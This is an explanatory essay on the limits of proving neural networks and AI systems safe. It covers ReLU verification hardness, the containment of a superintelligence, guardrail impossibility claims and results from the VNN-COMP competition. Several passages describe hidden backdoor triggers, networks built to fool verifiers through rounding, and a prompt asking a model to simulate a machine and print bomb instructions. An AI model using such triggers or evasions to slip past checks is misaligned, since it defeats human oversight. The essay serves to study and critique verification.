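The first line is 0 if `a` is exactly 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. Its unit is off if `a` is below one half and on if `a` is above, so its state represents a yes-or-no choice about Ann. The second line does the same for Ben. The third line is 1 if neither guest comes and 0 otherwise. The fourth is 1 if both come and 0 otherwise.

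The output is 0 when Ann comes and Ben doesn't, or the other way round. If we add rules that no guest list can satisfy together, the output is at least 1 on every input. Fractional inputs can't bring it below 1, because moving `a` away from 0 or 1 adds as much to the first line as it can take away from any broken rule. So the property "the output never falls below one half" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

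A puzzle with 60 guests has over a quintillion possible guest lists, but its network needs only one unit for each guest and one for each rule. A checker that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The on/off states are also the only source of difficulty, because once we know the state of each unit, every `max` disappears, leaving linear equations and inequalities that computers solve quickly. With N units there are up to 2<sup>N</sup> combinations of states. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that a solver may have to consider both states of some units separately to be sure of finishing, but often doesn't need to. A network trained to recognise handwriting may be much easier to check than one built from a puzzle.

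### Longer inputs and larger memories

A transformer scores every position in its input, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each. Theorists often study a simplified version that takes information only from the highest-scoring position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) argues that studying this version is a step towards understanding real transformers, partly because they often take most of their information from very few positions.

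Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that deciding whether a simplified transformer accepts at least one input, when inputs can be any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve this problem, but under standard assumptions every such algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

This is because a small transformer can check a very long count. One example accepts only inputs that list 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a suitable symbol after each number. A subtler encoding lets a transformer of modest size check a count up to 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup>, which for N = 10 is about 10<sup>308</sup>. The shortest input it accepts is then far too long to write down. The problem is just as hard if the transformer rounds every number to a fixed number of digits.

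Real language models accept only a limited amount of text, called the context window. With that limit, every bad input is short enough to confirm by running the model on it, so the problem is only about as hard as the one for ReLU networks. It is still hard. A window of 100,000 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10<sup>500,000</sup> different texts.

Whether the same limits apply to recurrent networks depends on the precision of the numbers they store. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a network that stores D numbers of k bits each has at most 2<sup>kD</sup> internal states, so an algorithm can in principle follow all of them. With unlimited precision, a single number can hold a list of any length. For example, 0.352 can stand for the list 3, 5, 2. To put 7 at the front, the network adds 7 and divides by 10, which gives 0.7352. To remove the 7, it multiplies by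 10 and subtracts 7. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with this kind of memory can carry out every computation, but no physical computer stores numbers with unlimited precision.

A language model can use its own text as memory. It does a fixed amount of work to choose the next word fragment, adds that fragment to the text, and reads the text again. If the text can grow without limit, a suitable transformer can carry out any computation step by step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 proof of this, *Attention is Turing complete*, and a 2025 paper that makes a similar claim about prompting.

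Rice's theorem then applies even to a single model with fixed weights, because its prompts serve as the programs. A prompt could describe a machine M and ask the model to simulate M and print a forbidden sentence if M stops. If the model follows such instructions reliably, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the model will ever print the sentence.

A limited context window removes this power. If the model sees only the last 100,000 fragments and chooses the next one by a fixed rule, it must eventually start repeating itself, like any program with finite memory. Tools can restore the power. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions it chooses, such as editing files or running commands. Files can hold whatever no longer fits in the window, so the model only has to read the current note from a file, follow a fixed table of rules and write the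 next note, which is all that a Turing machine does. An agent that can run Python doesn't need to do this, because a user can ask it to run `combined`.

Melo and colleagues make the same point about loops. A model that always finishes its answer can be part of an agent that nobody can be sure will finish. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, although `rebel` showed that programs with a deadline can still take a lot of computation to check.

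### What the weights reveal

Anyone with a model's weights can run it, so they can do everything an outside tester can, and sometimes much more.

Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs and does harm only on one secret combination. An outsider who tries combinations at random has a 1 in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of finding it on each try. In the simplest design, a single unit detects the combination. Each input that should be "yes" has a weight of 1, and each that should be "no" has a weight of −1. If k inputs should be "yes", the unit adds the weights of the inputs that are "yes" and subtracts k − 1. The result is positive only for the secret combination, so anyone who can read the weights can work out the combination from their signs.

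Someone who can read the weights may also be able to prove that no such combination exists. An outsider who knows nothing about the network's design would have to try every input to prove this, because any untried one might be the trigger.

But a designer can hide the trigger by making it the solution to a large guest-list puzzle. A reader who can see all the rules still has to solve the puzzle to find the trigger.

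In a 2001 paper on obfuscation, Boaz Barak and colleagues asked how much more can be learned by reading a circuit's design than by running the circuit. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it, and a circuit is a finite arrangement of logic gates. Every question about a circuit's behaviour is decidable, so the only issue is how quickly it can be decided. Barak and colleagues conjectured a "scaled-down Rice's theorem": if a fast algorithm can decide a property of behaviour from the design of any circuit, then a fast algorithm can also decide it by only running the circuit on chosen inputs. The secret combination above isn't a counterexample, because reading the signs works for one simple design, not for every circuit.

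Nobody has proved the conjecture. A proof would also show that no method is fast on every NP-complete problem, which would settle the most famous open question in computer science. But Barak and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the conjecture fails for questions about certain special families of circuits. Their counterexample uses a program that contains a hidden password and takes other programs as input. It outputs a secret if the input program responds correctly to the password. The program itself responds correctly, so anyone who has its text can feed the text back into it and obtain the secret without understanding any of the text. Someone who can only run the program has to guess the password.

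In 2022 cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no efficient outside test will find, and that for some kinds of model even an efficient inspection of the weights won't find it.

### Containing a superintelligence

Some researchers have concluded from the halting problem that nobody can make advanced AI safe. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a machine far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act.

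Their proof uses a version of `combined` that harms people instead of dividing by zero, so it does harm exactly when the machine it simulates stops. This means no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that the superintelligence can simulate every computation, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can perform at least one operation that harms people.

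It follows that no control procedure can be right about every program and input, but it may still be possible to keep a machine from doing harm. The definition also requires the procedure to let every harmless action through, so a procedure that always blocks the machine doesn't count, even though it would prevent all harm. And many containment proposals aim to remove the harmful operation that the proof assumes. For example, a Python interpreter can simulate every computation, so no algorithm can predict what every script will do, but if the computer has no network connection, none of those scripts can send an email.

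Alfonseca and colleagues reply that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence and that any channel of communication with it is risky. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about people and machines, and the halting problem doesn't support it.

The main objection to most arguments of this kind is that a particular system may be verifiable even if no method can verify every system. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the containment proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs". Großmann, who argues that alignment is unsolvable in general, accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Pérez-Acle adds that such theorems don't give the probability that a deployed agent will do harm.

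Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to suggest how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines would ever halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to judge than these. Eight years later, a group of mostly amateur researchers had worked out whether each five-state machine halts, even though no general method exists for deciding this for all programs.

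### Choosing a system that comes with a proof

Melo and colleagues start from a similar theorem but are more hopeful, concluding that developers can still build AI systems with proven guarantees. They assume a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would return True for all its outputs. But developers can start with components proven to have this property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof.

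The simplest such design is a filter. The system computes an output and passes it to the judge. If the judge rejects it, the system sends a fixed reply that the judge is known to accept. Every output that leaves the system is therefore one the judge accepts, whatever network is inside, as long as the network and the judge always finish. A limit on the number of steps ensures that they do.

This proof is correct, but its usefulness depends on how good the judge is. Melo and colleagues identify the main practical difficulty as writing a program that recognises unacceptable outputs. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that results from several outputs together. For example, an agent might save a harmless-looking file and later run it.

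Melo and colleagues also claim that a guarantee of stopping makes a system's other properties decidable. That is true only if the system has finitely many possible inputs. As explained in an earlier section, no algorithm can decide whether a program returns 0 on every whole number, even if the program always stops. A decidable question may also take too long to answer. They suggest limiting the number of steps to something like 2<sup>80</sup>, which would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

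A more serious objection is that useful AI systems may not fit any design that comes with a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They thought machines would need these features to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

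The point about the language is weak, because programmers can write easily checked programs in any language. Airbus's flight control software is written in C, which is Turing-complete, and Astrée still proved that it has no run-time errors.

A much stronger point is that proving an AI system never harms anybody would require a mathematical description of people and their surroundings, which nobody has. Developers may be able to prove that a system never calls a particular function or never exceeds a speed limit, but whether that prevents harm depends on facts outside the proof. Training also selects weights for performance, not for ease of analysis. The theorems don't determine how much capability developers would have to give up for a proof, which is an engineering question.

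### Systems that rewrite themselves

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita responds directly to Melo and colleagues, arguing that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop doesn't solve the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot constructed a statement that describes a complete run of a machine M. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M stops.

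Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, but accepts that an algorithm can check any single finite system, although the check may take far too long. Checking a single system would give Melo and colleagues most of what they need, since a developer wants a guarantee about the machine that will actually run. A proof about one particular program can also cover infinitely many sizes at once. For example, people have proved that sorting programs work on lists of every length.

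The preprint's most distinctive theorem concerns AI systems that modify themselves. In the theorem, a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. The successor's behaviour must depend only on the original program's behaviour, and the rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these and some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

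Gumbau Mezquita infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next modification. This doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example shows. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and its successor answers no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so once we know that a program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be, and the only difficulty is finding out whether the present program is safe.

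The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it never gives a forbidden reply to an even number, and its successor replies to each number n as the old program replied to n + 1. The successor's safety then depends on the old program's replies to odd numbers, and we can't infer anything about those from the old program's safety.

Developers can choose the rule for approving changes as well as the system. They could let a system replace itself only if it supplies a proof that its successor is safe. A checker would then block every unsafe change, along with some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and treats the blocked safe changes as its drawback.

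The preprint also rejects having one AI system supervise another. It argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it is just as hard to verify and needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be very simple. Rocq, a far simpler program than Claude, checked the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about software libraries.

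Another theorem covers checking schemes that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others, so the scheme will pass it at every stage. The theorem is correct for tests. The preprint also claims that every checker that finishes in finite time must work this way, which is wrong because a checker can also read the program. Range analysis, for example, reads the program and covers every pass of a loop in a few rounds.

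The preprint's conclusion is more cautious than its argument. It leaves open whether any particular system will ever become unsafe and calls this an empirical question.

### How rare are safe networks?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe, highly capable AI is impossible for five separate mathematical reasons. One is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of the guest-list result, since the task is to confirm that no bad input exists rather than to find one.

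The proof takes a logical formula and builds a system that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and no known method can quickly check whether a formula is always true for every formula. Yao assumes that the system can represent any yes-or-no function of m inputs and that "perfectly safe" means safe on every input.

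The theorem is sound, but Yao applies it too broadly. He extends it to systems that may fail occasionally, as long as the permitted failure rate is below the smallest possible rate above zero. For a system with m yes-or-no inputs, with every combination equally likely, that smallest rate is 2<sup>−m</sup>. He claims that a tolerance of one failure in a billion is below this rate, but that is false for 30 or more inputs, because 2<sup>−m</sup> is then less than a billionth. About three billion random tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion. That is a lot of testing, but the number of tests doesn't grow with m.

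Random tests provide little evidence about inputs that an attacker chooses, and Yao rightly objects that a capable system may seek out rare cases itself. These are reasons to want guarantees about the worst input. But the theorem is about the worst network, so it shows only that some networks are very hard to verify. If developers manage to verify a different network, the guarantee covers that network's worst input too. They would face the hardest networks only if a person or an AI system had designed a network to resist checking.

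Yao also argues that safe networks have "measure zero" among all networks, so a random choice of weights would have no chance of producing one. A network with a single unit refutes this. Let its output be wx + b, where the input x lies between 0 and 1, and call an output harmful if it is above zero. Every choice with w below 1 and b below −1 is safe. These choices fill a whole region of the (w, b) plane, so they don't have measure zero. Yao's proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe networks having measure zero, which is true but doesn't imply that the safe networks inside the boundary have measure zero.

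His own simulation is also evidence against his claim. Of 50,000 random systems, 186 (0.372 per cent) had less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a hazard. If such systems had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none. They were rare in this sample, but developers don't choose weights at random.

### A proof about guardrails

Most language models have guardrails, which are filters and rules meant to block requests for things like bomb-making instructions. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that attackers can always find a prompt that gets past them. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced the result the following month as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a finite set of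 mathematical rules can prove.

The theorem concerns a checker that verifies proofs of statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev shows that for every such checker, there is a true statement of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits" that has no proof the checker accepts.

Such statements are often true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts (anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text) but only finitely many programs of at most n bits. Suppose a program goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then outputs that x. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about 20 bits to write if n is a million. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever output a prompt x, the statement the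 checker had just accepted would be false, because a program of fewer than a million bits would have output x. A sound checker therefore never accepts such a proof.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails therefore doesn't follow. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, and the theorem applies to it. But a filter that searches for the word enforces this policy perfectly.

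Vassilev also gives a version for models with a limited context window. For such models, a complete list of the forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect filter, but it would be far too long to store.

A valid argument about guardrails has to consider what the model would do with the prompt. Suppose a model with unlimited working memory is asked to simulate a machine M and print bomb instructions if M ever stops. A perfect filter would have to block this request if M eventually stops and allow it otherwise, but no algorithm can determine for every M whether it stops. A filter can still be sound if it blocks all requests of this form, though it will then refuse some harmless ones. Großmann also cites 2026 work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. That result, too, is about specially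 constructed models.

Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and limit the damage a successful attack can do. The best evidence he cites is a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with prompts. Most individual attacks failed, but attackers who kept trying got nearly every agent to break its rules.

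## How is a property of a neural network proved, and how far does this reach?

An attacker needs only one input that works, so a useful guarantee has to cover every input in some range. No known method can quickly prove such guarantees for every network, but practical tools can for many. They borrow from range analysis of ordinary programs, calculating bounds that hold for every input in the range. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases.

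### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, `a` and `b`, each between −1 and 1, and two units:

```
y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a - b)
```

The largest possible value of y is 2. If both units are on, y is (a + b) + (a − b), which is 2a. If only one is on, y is a + b or a − b, and if neither is on, y is 0. None of these can exceed 2.

Checking every combination of on and off works for two units but not for two thousand. A faster method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. Both a + b and a − b lie in [−2, 2], so each unit outputs something in [0, 2], and y is at most 4. This bound is far too high, because reaching 4 would require b to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work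 well in practice.

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. Between −2 and 2, the line (z + 2)/2 meets ReLU(z) at both ends and lies above it everywhere else. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (a + b + 2)/2 + (a − b + 2)/2 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The two b's cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs.

Splitting the inputs also helps. If b is at least 0, then a − b is at most 1, so intervals give y ≤ 2 + 1 = 3. If b is at most 0, the bounds on the two units swap, so again y ≤ 3.

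| Method | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 3? | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | No | No |
| Linear bounds | 3 | Yes | No |
| Intervals, splitting b at 0 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds, splitting b at 0 | 2.67 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds, splitting b at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows improve because narrower ranges allow tighter lines. When b is between 0 and 1, a + b lies in [−1, 2] and a − b lies in [−2, 1]. The lines for these ranges are 2(z + 1)/3 and (z + 2)/3. They add up to a + (b + 4)/3, which is at most 8/3.

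Linear bounds have little advantage on this network, because intervals also prove y ≤ 2.5 if we split b into the same four pieces, but the advantage is large on larger networks. Suppose we add up the outputs of 30 copies of the network, each with its own two inputs, and want to prove that the total never exceeds 90. Linear bounds prove this without splitting, because they show that each copy's output is at most 3. Intervals give a bound of 120, and splitting one copy's b at 0 lowers it by only 1. To reach 90, we would have to split b in all 30 copies, which makes 2<sup>30</sup> pieces, or about a billion.

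Linear bounds alone would never prove that the total is at most 75. Tools therefore use branch and bound. They calculate a bound for a piece of the problem, accept the piece if the bound is good enough, and otherwise split the piece and try again on each part.

A tool can also split on whether a unit is on or off. In the original network, if the second unit is off, y is ReLU(a + b), which is at most 2. If the second unit is on, the linear bound on y is (a + b + 2)/2 + a − b, which can reach 3, so the tool also splits on the first unit. Then y is 2a if the first unit is on and a − b if it is off, and neither exceeds 2. These three cases prove that the maximum is exactly 2.

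The choice of lines also affects how tight the bounds are. If a later layer subtracts a unit's output, an upper bound on the result needs a line below that unit's ReLU, such as αz for any α between 0 and 1. For ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), α = 1 gives an upper bound of 3, while α = 1/2 gives 2, which is exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes step by step to tighten its bounds. It does this on graphics processors while splitting on units.

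Bounding cannot prove a false claim, so many tools also search for a counterexample, often by changing the input in small steps that bring the output closer to violating the claim. For the false claim y ≤ 1.9, such a search could end at a = 1 and b = 0.

### Small changes to one picture

An image classifier gives each class a score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Most proofs about classifiers concern robustness, which means that a small change to an input doesn't change the answer. Take a picture x* that the network puts in class c, and let ε be the largest permitted change to any pixel value. The claim is that for every picture x with |x<sub>i</sub> − x*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε at every position i,

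score<sub>c</sub>(x) − score<sub>j</sub>(x) > 0 for every other class j.

Each difference between scores is a number the network computes, so a tool can look for a lower bound on it, just as we looked for an upper bound on y.

A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step of brightness on the usual scale of 256 levels. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same. A single proof therefore covers about 10<sup>1465</sup> pictures.

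Even so, robustness is a much weaker property than "the network recognises stop signs". Nobody can write the stronger property as a formula over pixels, because the formula would have to distinguish every picture that shows a stop sign, at any angle and in any light, from every picture that doesn't. A formula that did this could be used to recognise stop signs in place of the network.

A robustness claim avoids this problem by comparing the network's output on one picture with its outputs on nearby pictures, so a network that labels every picture a stop sign is perfectly robust. The claim also covers only pictures close to the original. A photograph taken one step to the left differs in most pixels by much more than 1/255, so it needs a new proof.

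Some researchers describe the changes in physical terms instead. In one set of problems from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, the tools must determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera has moved. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

People can write better specifications when a network's inputs have a clear meaning. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network's five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can specify a range of situations and the advice that would be unacceptable in them. For example, a rule could forbid advice to stay on course when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

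### 3,373 questions about 467 networks

Eight teams took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The July 2026 contest had thirteen tools. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit of usually no more than a few minutes.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions correctly, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182 with counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions concerned two tiny networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN answered all of those and 91 per cent of the rest.

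Its results varied greatly from one group of networks to another:

| Networks | Weights in each | Questions | Proved | Refuted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers (100 kinds of object) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
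| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first attempts at the ACAS Xu questions took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within about two minutes each. Splitting accounts for much of this progress. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which calculates linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

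The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. Most units then probably stay on or stay off for every allowed input, and a tool never needs to split on such a unit. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines approximate these products less closely than they approximate a ReLU.

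These shares don't show how often a tool would succeed on a randomly chosen picture. The transformer questions exclude pictures that a simple method could already prove robust and pictures for which a search found a counterexample.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such networks in cars. The two best networks classify more than 95 per cent of German test pictures correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness claims, which covered three pictures per network at five sizes of change. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the claims.

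### Wrong verdicts

When a tool reports that a property is refuted, it supplies an input that anyone can run through the network to check. It supplies no evidence for a verdict of "proved", so the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the right answer. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and earns 10 for a correct one.

Ladner and colleagues count verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Five of the thirteen tools had no such verdicts, and α,β-CROWN had one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. A new tool called Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it printed.

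The tool in second place, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions correctly and had no wrong verdicts. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. Its success shows how well a language model can write a verifier. But its 1,947 proofs are less trustworthy than the ones Claude wrote for software libraries, because Rocq checked every step of those proofs and nobody has independently checked Vibecheck's.

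Two groups of questions test the tools themselves. One uses networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, like the guest list in the previous section. The other uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple had 14 invalid results on the puzzles, and NeuralSAT had eight on the hidden counterexamples.

The transformer questions lack this protection. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while no other tool reported more than 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's 200 proofs is false. But a false proof would probably go unnoticed, because the selection had removed the pictures with easily found counterexamples. ACT also had ten invalid results elsewhere. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

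### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training pictures. Certified training also calculates bounds on the network's scores over the neighbourhood of each picture, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst score those bounds allow. The network learns to be robust in a way that a coarse analysis can confirm, much as programmers learn to write code that Linux's verifier will accept.

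This lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include six networks made with recent methods of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and on which a tool proves it robust. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Test pictures and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
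| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way have classified more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly for years. Networks trained to be provably robust against changes of 2/255 are therefore at least ten percentage points less accurate, and those trained for 8/255 nearly 40 points less. Even for these networks, the tool can't prove robustness for many of the pictures they classify correctly.

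Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures for the wide network, even with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. If every picture that timed out could be proved robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

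The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical results showing that a given network has a counterpart that behaves almost identically and for which intervals give nearly exact bounds. But the known construction probably makes this second network exponentially large, and the theory doesn't show how to find a small one by training.

### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

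The proofs so far treat a network as a formula over exact numbers, but computers round their results. A careful tool allows for rounding in its own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this does not guarantee anything about the network people actually run, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions.

For example, the common double-precision format can't represent 2<sup>53</sup> + 1. If the computer rounds down, (2<sup>53</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>53</sup> gives 0, while (2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup>) + 1 gives 1. If a tool uses the second order, every step is exact and it calculates the range [1, 1], which is right for exact arithmetic. But a device that uses the first order gets 0, which is outside that range.

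To be sure of covering the device's result, the tool would have to allow for every order in which the device might add the numbers. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a unit in a large network may add thousands. Graphics processors split the additions among many small processors working at once, so the order can change from one run to the next.

Rounding errors are tiny on most networks and matter only if two scores are almost equal. An attacker who supplies the network can make them matter much more. The sum 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, a shorter format. The attacker could add units that compute 1 minus this sum and multiply the result by a huge weight. These units contribute nothing in exact arithmetic, so the network can still be proved robust, but in single precision they can change the answer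 to any class the attacker chooses.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested failed on these networks. Requiring a safety margin between the output scores wouldn't help, because the attacker can make the hidden behaviour shift the scores by as much as necessary.

One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of digits after the point and has a known limit on its rounding error. Another is to prove the property for a particular program on a particular machine, which fixes the order of the additions. Anthropic and Theorem took this approach for compiled software libraries.

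The competition faces the same problem when two tools disagree, and its official answer can depend on how one piece of software rounds. The organisers run every counterexample through a fixed version of the software that executes networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrides any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tools aren't penalised.

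### Proofs about language models

Current proofs may cover only a small part of a language system, as the competition's sentence classifiers show. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then sorts the lists into two classes. One of these networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The tools check whether the small network gives the right answer throughout a box-shaped region that contains the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. They proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

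In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove a property of a whole transformer on all its inputs. They trained very small transformers to output the largest number in a list. This task has an exact specification, so one can prove that the model is right on at least a certain share of all lists.

The simplest way to prove that a model always outputs the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs. Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose it gives the largest number the highest score and then copies that number to its output. A checker can then use the weights to test whether each larger number outscores each smaller one by a wide enough margin. This requires comparing only 4,096 pairs of numbers, and the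 result covers every list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as turning an explanation of a model into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee or a shorter calculation. An explanation that leaves out something important gives a lower guarantee, but one that is still correct.

The method has trouble with the parts of the weights that follow no recognisable pattern. A short proof can't track them individually, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer at once. These worst-case assumptions add up from one step to the next until the guarantee is worthless. The transformers in the 2024 work had a single layer and lacked components that language models use.

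*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for a transformer that does addition on a clock face and for models of related mathematical operations. It says the main bottleneck is that each proof must be written by hand, and it tries using a second network to extract the explanation automatically. Language models can now write very long proofs about software, so they may remove some of that work too. But they would still have to find a short way to account for the patternless parts of the weights.

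Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger models but proved a much narrower property in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, each of which gives its own scores to the positions in the text. They asked whether a head still gives its highest score to the same word after small changes to the numbers that represent the text.

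Earlier researchers, looking at single inputs, had identified two heads in the first layer as detectors of repeated names. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that contained a repeated name. They proved that one head kept its focus in all 60 sentences when each number could change by up to 0.0005, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. When the numbers could change by up to 0.002, they could not prove it for either head.

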